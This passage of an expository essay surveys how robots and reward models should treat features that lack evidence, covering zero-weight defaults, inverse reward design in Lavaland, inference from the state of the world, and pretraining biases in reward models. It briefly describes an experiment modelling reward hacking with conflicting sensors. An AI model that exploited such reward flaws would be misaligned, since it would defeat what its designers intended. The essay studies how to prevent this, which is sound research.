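The first premise, that either sign is equally likely, depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose training has shown that the robot should lose 0.3 points for each ordinary floor tile it drives on, because its wheels wear the tile down. One designer uses two features, the total number of tiles and the number of strange tiles. With zero weight on the second feature, the robot also loses 0.3 points for each strange tile. Another designer counts ordinary and strange tiles separately. With zero weight on strange tiles, the robot loses nothing for driving on them and will take detours to do so. Both designers followed the default, but their penalties for driving on twenty strange tiles differ by 6 points.

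Beliefs balanced around zero in the first design are balanced around −0.3 in the second, so a lack of evidence alone doesn't determine the balance point. Philosophers know this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one.

Someone could also spread the probability evenly over explanations instead of signs. The strange floor might be new linoleum, fresh varnish, wet paint, cracked glass or a rubber track for robots. Crossing it would be harmful under three of these five explanations and beneficial under only one.

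The premise has another problem in places that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If they have put the furniture where they want it and set the thermostat to a temperature they like, a careless change is much more likely to make the room worse than better. Some researchers use this fact to infer missing weights from the state of the world. This inference is less useful for an empty warehouse, whose temperature nobody chose.

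The problem is worse when the feature takes resources to maintain. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot lowers the features its proxy leaves out to free resources for the ones it includes. If somebody has been paying to heat a room, they probably care about its temperature, so a robot that turns off the heating to save electricity is likely to move the temperature in the wrong direction.

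### A zero slope is not indifference

A default weight of zero has a subtler problem when people have already arranged the world to suit them. Once someone has adjusted a feature to the level they like best, a small change in either direction makes almost no difference to them. Suppose the feature contributes −s² to the reward, where s is the distance from that level. The slope at s = 0 is zero, so a weight of zero is correct there. A change of 0.1 lowers the reward by only 0.01, but a change of 5 lowers it by 25, which a weight of zero would miss.

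With zero weight on temperature, the cleaning robot from the earlier example opened a window rather than running a heater or using a fan. Suppose the room was already at the owner's ideal temperature, and a change of s degrees lowers the score by s². The window cools the room by 3 degrees and scores −20 − 9 = −29. The heater warms it by 4 degrees and scores −22 − 16 = −38. The fan doesn't change the temperature and scores −26, so it is now the best choice. It remains the best as long as each squared degree lowers the score by more than two-thirds of a point.

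The designer could add the squared change as a feature, but if there is no evidence about that feature either, the default gives it zero weight too. The default then sets both the slope and the curvature to zero, even though we have good reason to think that the curve bends downwards for a carefully chosen temperature.

The damage from this error grows with the power of the system. A system that can change the feature ten times as much can do a hundred times as much damage, and testing small changes would give hardly any warning of this.

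### Two routes and a small chance of damage

Even without curvature, the expected weight may not be zero. Route A has five strange tiles and scores −10 + 5w, and Route B scores −14.

| Belief about w | Expected w | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | 0 | −10 | −14 | A |
| 10% chance of −10, otherwise 0 | −1 | −15 | −14 | B |
| 10% chance of −10, 10% chance of +2, otherwise 0 | −0.8 | −14 | −14 | Tie |
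| 10% chance of −10, 10% chance of +10, otherwise 0 | 0 | −10 | −14 | A |

In the second row, the tiles are probably harmless, so zero is by far the most likely weight. But the argument for the default holds only if the average weight is zero, and here it is −1, low enough to make Route B better. The choice changes once the chance of damage exceeds 8%.

The third row adds an equal chance that the tiles are beneficial. Harm and benefit are now equally likely, which is the argument's premise, but the average is still negative because the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. This imbalance is common in practice. For example, a rubber track saves the robot a little wear, while wheel marks in fresh varnish mean someone has to redo the floor.

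The last row has the symmetry the argument requires, and the default gives the right answer on average. The robot also accepts a 10% chance of scoring −60. Someone who objects to that gamble is averse to risk, but can still agree that the expected weight is zero.

A defender of the default can fairly ask where the 10% came from. If the designer has a reason to suspect varnish, there is some evidence, and the rule for features without evidence doesn't apply. But then the default rarely applies, because anyone who can describe a feature as "a floor the robot has never crossed" or "distance to a person" already knows something about how people usually feel about such things. The default is easiest to defend for features nobody knows anything about, and designers rarely think to list those.

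### Indifference or inattention?

Designers also have to decide which features lack evidence, and demonstrations can mislead them about this. Merker and colleagues model the probability that a person demonstrates a particular path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is the feature's weight and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it. (The β here has nothing to do with the penalty in language-model training.) Attention and weight appear only as a product, so the demonstrations can reveal only the product.

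If two paths differ only in that one passes a unit further from the laptop, a person who gives this distance a weight of 1 and has full attention (β = 1) picks the further path 73% of the time. A person with a weight of 10 and an attention of 0.1 picks it equally often.

A method that assumes people pay equal attention to every feature will estimate a weight of 1 for both people. It will estimate a weight of 0 for anyone who forgot about the laptop, just as it would for someone who didn't care about it. More demonstrations of the same kind only increase its confidence. The zero is wrong despite plentiful data, so a designer looking for gaps in the evidence would have no reason to check it.

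The ambiguity extends beyond attention. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't identify the right one. Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour from tasks with known rewards, then train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour.

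A network trained to reduce squared error gives an alternative to zero, because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the true rewards that go with the observed behaviour. Suppose the training data include many people who carried a cup past a laptop at varying distances, and the average weight they gave to distance was 0.4. A well-trained network would assign roughly that weight to the next person who behaved this way. Learning this kind of base rate requires a dataset with known rewards, drawn from people who behave like those the robot will meet later.

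### A prior in three parts

In their follow-up, Merker and colleagues distinguish cases that the zero-weight default treats the same. Before asking any questions, the robot sorts its features into three groups and gives each group a different starting belief, or prior. Each prior is a bell curve described by its mean and its precision, which is one divided by the variance.

| Feature | Mean | Precision |
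|---|---|---|
| Well taught | What the demonstrations suggest | What the demonstrations support |
| Relevant but unattended | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Positive, set by a language model's confidence |

A precision of zero means that the curve is completely flat, so the robot's later questions alone determine the weight. For irrelevant features, the robot sets the precision to

λ = c × τ,

where τ is the median precision of the well-taught features and c is the share of ten answers in which GPT-5.2 called the feature irrelevant. If τ is 20 and all ten answers agree, the belief has a standard deviation of 0.22. With six votes out of ten, it has a standard deviation of 0.29. The two are quite close, so a feature that the language model was unsure about still gets a fairly strong pull towards zero. Had a couple more votes gone the other way, the feature would have counted as relevant, and if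 the demonstrations had neglected it too, there would have been no pull at all.

The robot ranks paths by the mean of its beliefs, so this method still starts both unattended and irrelevant features at zero weight by default.

Simulations gave some support to starting at zero rather than using a misleading estimate. One version of the method pulled irrelevant features towards zero but still used the demonstrations as evidence about features nobody had attended to. It did better than the standard approach but worse than the full three-part prior. Merker and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit came from discarding that evidence.

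In some runs of the coffee task, the robot misclassified a feature as neglected when the simulated demonstrator had controlled it. This reset the robot's belief about the feature's weight to a mean of zero, so it chose worse paths until the answers to its questions replaced the lost information.

### Holding a feature equal instead of ignoring it

People can set features aside without claiming that they don't matter, as when someone says that quicker routes are better, "other things equal". In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman gave such statements a formal meaning. Under their definition, the statement about routes means that the quicker of two routes is better if they match in every other feature. It doesn't rank routes that differ in any other feature.

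Routes A and B cross different numbers of strange tiles, so "quicker is better, other things equal" doesn't rank them. The zero-weight default ranks A first. Suppose a Route C takes 12 minutes and crosses no strange tiles. C is better than B on either reading, but the "other things equal" reading still doesn't rank A against C, so the robot needs another rule to choose between them.

One route scores higher than another for every possible value of w only if both cross the same number of strange tiles and the first is quicker. This links the two readings, because the comparisons that hold when the designer knows nothing about w are exactly those where other things are equal. Knowing something about w lets the designer compare more routes. If the designer knows that w lies between −10 and +2, for example, a route with five extra tiles is certain to be better if it saves more than 50 minutes.

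CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, extend the idea to preferences that depend on each other. Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out the method in detail in 2004. Suppose a passenger prefers travelling by day, and prefers the scenic road by day but the motorway by night. A CP-net stores these as separate statements, each of which applies when everything else is equal. Comparing trips that differ in one feature at a time then ranks all four without anyone supplying a number: scenic by day, motorway by day, motorway by night, scenic by night. If the passenger has given no preference about some feature, the network doesn't rank trips that differ in it.

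Applied strictly, this kind of neutrality would leave a robot unable to act, since almost any two real outcomes differ in some feature. A designer has to choose which features count as the "other things", and these can't include a feature that the system can't represent. The rule also doesn't prevent damage. If two routes each cross five unfamiliar tiles, the rule treats them as equal in that respect, so the robot may pick the quicker one and ruin the floor.

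### Equal weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended a very different kind of neutrality, giving features equal weight when we know which ones matter but not how much. He found that for predictions such as how well applicants would do in graduate school, simple sums of a few relevant measures often predicted better than experts did, and compared well with weights estimated statistically from small samples.

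Before weighting the features, the method divides each one by its standard deviation and negates those for which less is better. The division keeps the units from affecting the result, as they did when the cleaning robot used equal weights. The negation requires knowing the sign of every weight.

To see how much the sign matters, suppose the true reward is 2x₁ + x₂, where both features have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5. The table gives the correlation between the true reward and three ways of scoring the outcomes when the sign of x₁'s weight is known and the sign of x₂'s weight is not.

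| Score | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ (equal weights, right sign) | 0.98 |
| x₁ (zero weight on x₂) | 0.94 |
| x₁ − x₂ (equal weights, wrong sign) | 0.19 |

Including x₂ helps a little if we get its sign right but does great harm if we get it wrong. Equal weights give a higher average correlation than zero weight on x₂ only if we are at least 95% sure of the sign. When the sign is unknown, this asymmetry is a better argument for zero weight than the claim that both signs are equally likely.

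Equal weighting also helps little when a feature never varied in training, because standardising it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. Dawes was also predicting outcomes that others had produced, whereas a planner that optimises the equal-weight score can break the correlations that make the score accurate.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate about 70,000 pairs of chatbot answers on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding toxic language. It then trained a reward model to predict the ten ratings and combined the predictions into a single score. Every rule describes good behaviour, so we know the sign of each weight, as Dawes requires. The table shows how often the combined score picked the better answer in the safety section of RewardBench.

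| How the ratings are combined | First base model | Second base model |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rule | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random positive weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Less weight on noisier rules | 88.5% | 83.1% |

Equal weights did nearly as well as the best method on the first base model but worse than random weights on the second. The last figure in the table, 83.1%, may be a mistake. The five task scores behind it also appear in the extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), for another method on the first base model, where they average 87.3%.

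### What training does with a noisy rule

The method in the last row measures noise by the entropy of a rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings spread evenly over all possible values. With H for entropy, a rule's weight is proportional to

e^(−H/2).

Across the ten rules, Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy predicted people's choices less accurately, with a correlation between −0.84 and −0.96 depending on the dataset. They support the formula with a theorem about learning the weights from comparisons instead. If a rule rates the preferred answers no higher than the rejected ones, and its weight starts near zero, the weight stays near zero.

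The proof is based on how the loss changes with the rule's weight. Each comparison contributes the difference between the two answers' ratings, multiplied by a number that depends on the person's choice and the other rules. When the ratings are unrelated to people's choices, these contributions cancel over many comparisons, so training doesn't push the weight up or down.

The theorem covers only weights that start near zero, but the Bradley-Terry loss also pushes the weight on a purely noisy rule towards zero when it starts further away. Suppose the other rules correctly favour one answer by 1 point, and a noisy rule adds or subtracts 1 point at random. The average loss is about 0.68 when the noisy rule has a weight of 1, and 0.58 when it has a weight of 0. Standard training therefore automatically applies something like the zero-weight default to noisy features.

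If a feature doesn't vary in the training data, such as a rule on which every answer gets the same rating, the loss doesn't depend on its weight, so training leaves the weight at its initial value. The feature ends up with zero weight only if the developer started it at zero, and a developer who started it at 1 would end up with a weight of 1.

The entropy formula does the opposite of the default and gives the largest weight to a rule with constant ratings, because their entropy is zero. *ENCORE*'s extended version says constant ratings are unlikely from a capable language model, but suggests that if they occurred, they might correctly indicate that every answer satisfied the rule. A high weight on a safety rule that no answer has yet broken may not help, because the part of the reward model that predicts this rating would have seen only one value in training and could easily predict the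 same value for an answer that broke the rule.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of noise. A rule whose ratings were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for preferred answers, and between 0 and 0.5 for rejected ones, would have very high entropy and perfect accuracy. The theorem's proof relies on high entropy being equivalent to guessing, which was roughly true of these ten rules but isn't true in general.

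A rule with noisy scores can also be important. According to *ENCORE*, one of the noisiest rules was that a response should condemn violence. This may be because most of the conversations had nothing to do with violence, so the rater had no clear basis for a score. Giving the rule less weight made sense for predicting people's choices in this dataset. But the same low weight could be a mistake in a conversation about violence, just as it would be a mistake to ignore the laptop because the demonstrator was concentrating on the cup.

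### Leanings from the base model

A chatbot's reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Where the comparisons used to train the reward model contain no evidence about a feature, the reward depends on what the language model learned from that text. A developer can't simply set the feature's weight to zero, because the reward model has no list of named weights.

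Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured some of these inherited leanings in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

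Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In an earlier study of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

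The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words. To look for the largest differences without choosing words in advance, Christian and colleagues converted the gap between two language models into a reward. If p is the probability of a word under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the word's score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

Without the first factor, words that neither model would use could dominate the results. For one pair of small models, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 entries and "Love" ranked second to last.

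Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen language models still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, kept a striking gap, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

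These results mostly concern one-word answers and two kinds of value, and the controlled experiments used models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters. They still show that reward models trained on the same preferences can lean in different directions, so a lack of evidence doesn't make them all neutral. The gap narrowed, as one would expect if the base model acts like a prior, which has less influence as evidence accumulates. The base model's influence could last much longer on subjects the comparisons rarely cover than it did for love and freedom, but the experiments didn't test this.

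A penalty on large weights, a common way to keep a model simple, wouldn't necessarily give a feature without evidence zero weight. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the language model and trains a small set of additions to it. The penalty would shrink those additions, moving the reward model back towards the language model it came from, including its leanings.

This can be better or worse than a true zero, depending on the feature. A language model's training data probably includes a good deal about varnish, so a reward model built on it may penalise driving over a freshly varnished floor even if no comparison covered that. Merker and colleagues use the same kind of knowledge when they ask GPT-5.2 which features matter, but they can read and correct its answers before the robot moves. A developer who starts from Llama or Gemma gets thousands of tendencies at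 once and has to know what to ask to find any of them.

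## What can be inferred from what a designer left out?

A designer who writes a reward by hand has particular situations in mind, and these help explain what the reward leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt and grass, and her reward has no term for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava zero weight and drives into it. But a penalty for lava would have made no difference on those maps, so Alice could have left it out whether or not she minded lava.

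"Inverse Reward Design" proposes a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and compares this to how people understand language. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that the others aren't, because otherwise they would have said "all". The inference depends on what the speaker had seen. If they had looked at only half the crate, we can't infer anything about the other half from their remark.

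### Reading a reward in the light of its training environment

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*ᵀφ̃).

Here w̃ is the vector of weights the designer wrote and w* is the vector of true weights. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that results when the robot optimises the written reward in the training environment, so w*ᵀφ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. This β measures the designer's skill. A designer with β = 0 picks a reward at random, while a designer with a very high β almost always picks one of the best.

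Suppose Alice's training map has two routes. One takes 10 minutes on dirt, and the other is a 6-minute shortcut across four patches of grass. Each minute subtracts one point, and the true weight on a patch of grass is either 0 or −2. The dirt route scores −10, while the shortcut scores −6 if grass doesn't matter and −14 if it does. Suppose also that Alice can write only two rewards. One penalises grass and sends the robot along the dirt route, and the other ignores grass and sends it along the shortcut.

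Alice writes the first. With β = 1, she would do this 98% of the time if the true weight were −2, and 2% of the time if it were 0. A robot that began with even odds now assigns a 98% probability to Alice minding grass. If it assumed she was less skilled and used β = 0.5, that probability would be 88%.

The general formula for the robot's updated belief, or posterior, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w).

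P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) is the normalising constant, which adds up the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z̃(w), the robot would favour any candidate that scores everything highly. Adding 5 points to both of Alice's routes doesn't affect the choice between them, but with β = 1 it makes the exponential term 148 times larger. Z̃(w) grows by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

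Z̃(w) had only two terms in this example, but a real designer could write infinitely many rewards. For each of them, the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved in the training environment, which is a planning problem in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of rewards. The second adds up over paths through the training environment instead of over rewards:

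Z(w) = (sum over paths of exp(wᵀφ(path)))^β.

This is the constant used in a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot finds the behaviour that Alice's reward produces on the training map and treats it as if she had demonstrated it β times. The more reliable a designer the robot assumes she is, the larger β is.

### Why the robot learns nothing about lava

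On a map without lava, every path crosses zero lava cells, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the exponential term and in every term of the normalising constant. Alice's probability of writing the grass penalty stays at 98% or 2% whether lava is worth −100, 0 or +100. If the prior treats lava's weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior for lava is exactly as wide as the prior. Neither trusting Alice more nor testing on more maps without lava narrows it.

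This differs from the zero-weight default, which gives lava a weight of zero because Alice didn't mention it. It also differs from treating everything in Alice's reward as doubtful, because the robot is now confident about grass.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applied the same model to designers who write a separate reward for each of several training environments. The method assumes that each reward is independent evidence about the true one and combines the evidence. The robot then maximises expected reward, which gives any feature absent from every environment its average weight under the prior. If that average is zero, the robot still drives into the lava.

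### Planning for the worst sampled reward

To use this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and give each path the lowest score that any of those vectors assigns it. The robot then takes the path whose lowest score is highest. Such pessimism may not be wise in general, but here it favors paths that avoid lava.

They compared two versions of the planner. One finds the worst weight vector for the whole path, and the other finds the worst one for each step separately. The second is more cautious, and it avoided lava much more reliably. They suspect this is because the robot had only a limited sample of weight vectors. Suppose three terrains are new, and each has an independent 10% chance of a severe penalty in any sampled vector. A sample of 100 vectors will almost certainly include a severe penalty for each terrain, but the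 chance that at least one vector severely penalises all three is only about 10%.

Worst-case planning also has a problem that averaging doesn't. In the delivery example, Route A scores −10 + 5w and Route B scores −14, where w is the unknown weight on a strange tile. If the sampled values of w are −3 and +3, Route A's worst score is −25 and Route B's is −14, so the robot takes B.

Suppose the designer subtracts five from every tile count, so that Route A has a count of 0 and Route B has −5. For each value of w, the difference between the routes' scores is the same as before. But Route A now always scores −10, while Route B's worst score is −29, so the robot takes A. The robot's choice therefore depends on the feature's zero point, which is usually arbitrary.

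A cautious planner therefore needs a reference point, an outcome that it scores as zero under every sampled weight vector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered three:

- **The initial state.** When the robot is very unsure about everything else, it tends to stay where it is.
- **The average features seen in training.** When unsure, the robot tries to reproduce the outcomes that the written reward produced in training.
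- **The other available paths.** The robot subtracts log(sum over paths of exp(wᵀφ(path))) from each score, which compares a path with its alternatives under the same weights.

The table applies these to the two delivery routes, supposing that the average training trip took 12 minutes and crossed no strange tiles.

| Reference point | Route A's worst score | Route B's worst score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
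| Initial state, on ordinary floor | −25 | −14 | B |
| Average training trip | −13 | −2 | B |
| Other available paths | −11 | −19 | A |

With the last reference point, the robot tries to limit how much it could lose by choosing the wrong route, so missing a benefit counts as much as causing damage. Route A, which crosses the strange floor, is 11 points worse than Route B if the tiles are bad but 19 points better if they are good, so the robot takes Route A.

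The first two reference points agree here but can conflict in other cases. A robot that starts on the strange tiles and uses its initial state as the reference will treat ordinary floor as the risky option and may stay on the tiles. It would try to leave them if it used the training average instead.

In an initial comparison, the training average worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being similar enough that the robot could usually find a path much like the ones it had taken in training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

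### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They ran four versions and measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the first version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design couldn't rule out a severe penalty for lava, so it went around.

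The second version modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, each of which reported grass, dirt or target, and they always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor reported lava as a target and the other reported it as grass. The robot can't tell from the training maps which sensor the reward should rely on, so its sample includes rewards based on either one. If a target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, a lava cell's worst score is −0.2, while a real target scores +1 with both sensors, so the cautious robot heads for the real target.

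The other two versions had no feature for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one of these versions, the designer collected 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and targets, and fitted a linear reward that scored them at about −0.2, +0.1 and +1. Many different sets of the 50 weights give those three terrains the same average scores. Some of those sets penalise lava heavily, so worst-case planning avoided it.

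In the last version, the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and then assigned a reward to each label. This was much harder for every method. The classifier had to put lava into one of its three categories, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The labels also hid much of the uncertainty from inverse reward design, because a cell labelled as a target looks much like any other target.

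The method reliably avoided the lava in the first two versions and did about as well with the fitted linear reward. But the only new terrain on the test maps was harmful, so the experiments couldn't measure how much the method loses by avoiding everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would also avoid a pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed a version that asks them.

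### When the designer was careless

Inverse reward design protects people better when a designer fails to foresee something that was absent from training than when the designer overlooks something that was present in it.

Suppose the training map also contains flower beds. Alice's reward has no term for them, and the robot takes a 10-minute path across three of them instead of a 12-minute path around them. If flowers don't matter, a designer with β = 1 would accept this behaviour 88% of the time. If crossing each bed loses 2 points, she would accept it only 2% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot then assigns a 98% probability to flowers not mattering. This is the right conclusion if Alice watched the robot cross the flower beds, but she may have checked only whether it reached the target.

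Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the robot's confidence about flowers to 58%, but its confidence that Alice minds grass also falls, from 98% to 60%. A single β can't describe a designer who was careful about grass and careless about flowers. Merker and colleagues had the same problem with demonstrations and gave each feature its own attention factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their error model is simple and suggest replacing it with one that allows for systematic mistakes.

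An earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), addressed such mistakes by inferring people's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from sequences of actions in a small grid. It found that a few actions often fit several explanations. A written reward is a single piece of evidence, so it often fits several explanations too. If Alice wrongly believed that the flower beds were weeds, a better estimate of her general skill wouldn't reveal this.

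The method also needs at least one candidate reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each cell of Lavaland only as amounts of red, green and blue. Three weights on these colours probably can't reproduce every terrain's true score. The posterior could then be narrow and still contain no good candidate, and worst-case planning over bad candidates gives little protection.

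### An unbroken vase

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live and work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this evidence to fill gaps in a written reward. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot knows that she has been walking around the room and that the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

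Suppose the direct way across the room takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the way around takes 6. Each step subtracts a point, and the vase is worth either nothing or 5 points to Alice. If she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, she goes around 12% of the time when she doesn't care about the vase and 95% of the time when she does. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability the robot assigns to her caring rises from 50% to 89%. If it is still intact after three crossings, that probability is 99.8%.

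In general, the robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it adds up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the present state:

P(state | w) = sum over histories ending in that state of P(history | w).

Shah and colleagues look for the weights that best explain the state, given a bell-curve prior. For each possible history, they work out how to change the weights to make that history more likely. They then average these changes, giving more influence to histories that are more probable under the current weights. The robot acts on a combination of the inferred weights and the written reward.

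They compared this robot with three others. One followed only the written reward. Another was also penalized for changing any feature from its starting value. The third was penalized for making future states harder to reach. A tick means the robot did what people wanted, and "partly" means its success depended on the size of the penalty.

| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
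|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Moving toy train that could break | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Apples to harvest, no written reward | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Train needs batteries, reward mentions train | ✓ | partly | partly | ✓ |
| Train needs batteries, reward omits train | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Vase far from Alice's route | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The robot penalized for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery environment, the two penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The robot that inferred preferences observed that one battery was already gone and the train was still running, so it concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the other battery.

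In the apple environment, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had been empty earlier, and started picking more. This was correct in the test, but Shah and colleagues doubt that it is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice's shortest route did not pass near the vase, so the vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore inferred a weight close to zero and broke the vase on its way to a different door. The vase was a feature that did not vary in Alice's life, much like lava on her training maps.

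### What the robot must know about the past

The inference requires an account of how the world could have reached its current state. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a correct model of how actions change the room and a list of hand-written features, and they describe both assumptions as unrealistic. The robot also assumed that a single person had been acting in the room and that she mostly chose well.

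In the main tests, the robot also knew where Alice had started. When it instead treated every starting point as equally likely, it usually inferred weaker preferences, because in many of the possible histories she had no chance to break the vase. But this uncertainty now led it to avoid the distant vase, because her shortest route from some starting points would have crossed it.

What the robot learns also depends on how long it thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many purposes. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since an intact vase is stronger evidence after 100 steps than after 10. But it underestimates her interest in apples, because someone who wanted apples would have collected more than two in 100 steps.

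These experiments used grids small enough for a computer to consider every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with many joints. The researchers trained networks to predict the last action and the state before it, so they could simulate backwards from the present. They then simulated forwards from the resulting starting points, using a policy trained on the current reward. If the vase is intact in the backward simulations and broken in the forward ones, the method lowers the reward for a broken vase.

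In some cases, the method reproduced a simulated cheetah's skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot. The snapshots came from policies trained for that skill, so the state was the result of optimisation. The snapshots also included joint speeds, which a photograph of a room wouldn't show.

A separate network learned the features from a large set of other states. Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state doesn't contain enough information to learn them. If the method learned the features and the reward together, it might just reward being in the observed state.

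### States of the world that nobody chose

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as if people had chosen it from all possible states, which makes it easy to see where the inference can fail.

Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that underestimates how busy he is could conclude that he likes the mess. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want very much but didn't put there. The atmosphere has stayed breathable despite what people have done, so a robot that explains the world by human choices wouldn't infer that they want oxygen.

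Bob's room could lead the robot to a wrong weight, while oxygen would get a weight near zero. Shah and colleagues consider the oxygen problem minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems. A household robot has little effect on the atmosphere, but a system that manages industrial plants could change things that nobody has ever had to protect.

The inferred preferences can also conflict with the written reward. Inference from the state tends to favour keeping things as they are, while a person usually gives a robot a task because they want something to change. Shah and colleagues added the two rewards together and tuned the balance between them for each method they tested. This tuning requires the true reward, which nobody would have outside a test.

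### Using a language model as the prior

Inverse reward design leaves the prior unchanged for any feature that was absent from training, so the prior matters most where the designer gave no evidence. If the prior is the same for lava and gold, a cautious robot avoids both. A language model could supply a better prior because its training data includes a good deal of text about both.

Recent methods rely on the language model to different degrees. Merker and colleagues' three-part prior uses GPT-5.2 only to pick out irrelevant features. They tested the prior in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four whose true weight was zero. After asking a simulated person five questions, a robot that started from this prior earned 13.0% more reward than one that used the standard approach, averaged over 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. Only part of this gain came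 from the language model. Their study with twelve people didn't test the language model, because they gave the robot the correct sorting of features in advance.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combined demonstrations with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to it. During training, the method randomly changes each number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its score changes:

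loss = error on the demonstrations + λ × change in score caused by irrelevant numbers.

Hwang and colleagues simulated 242 different preferences over five features and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. A reward model that received the instruction but no relevance marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one with the marks.

They also tried setting the numbers marked irrelevant to zero, so that the reward model couldn't use them at all. This worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations increased. The penalty was more robust because strong evidence in the demonstrations could override a mistaken mark. A language model's marks therefore seem more useful as a prior than as a rule about which features to ignore.

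GPT-4o made more mistakes when the instructions were vague, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". GPT-5 generated possible meanings for these instructions by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path, and the right meaning was among them 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked relevant | Marked numbers that were truly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 79% |
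| Vague | 91% | 53% |
| Vague, then clarified | 88% | 71% |

With clearer instructions, GPT-4o marked far fewer irrelevant details but missed slightly more relevant ones. Missing relevant details is the more worrying mistake here, because the method pushes the weight on a missed feature towards zero.

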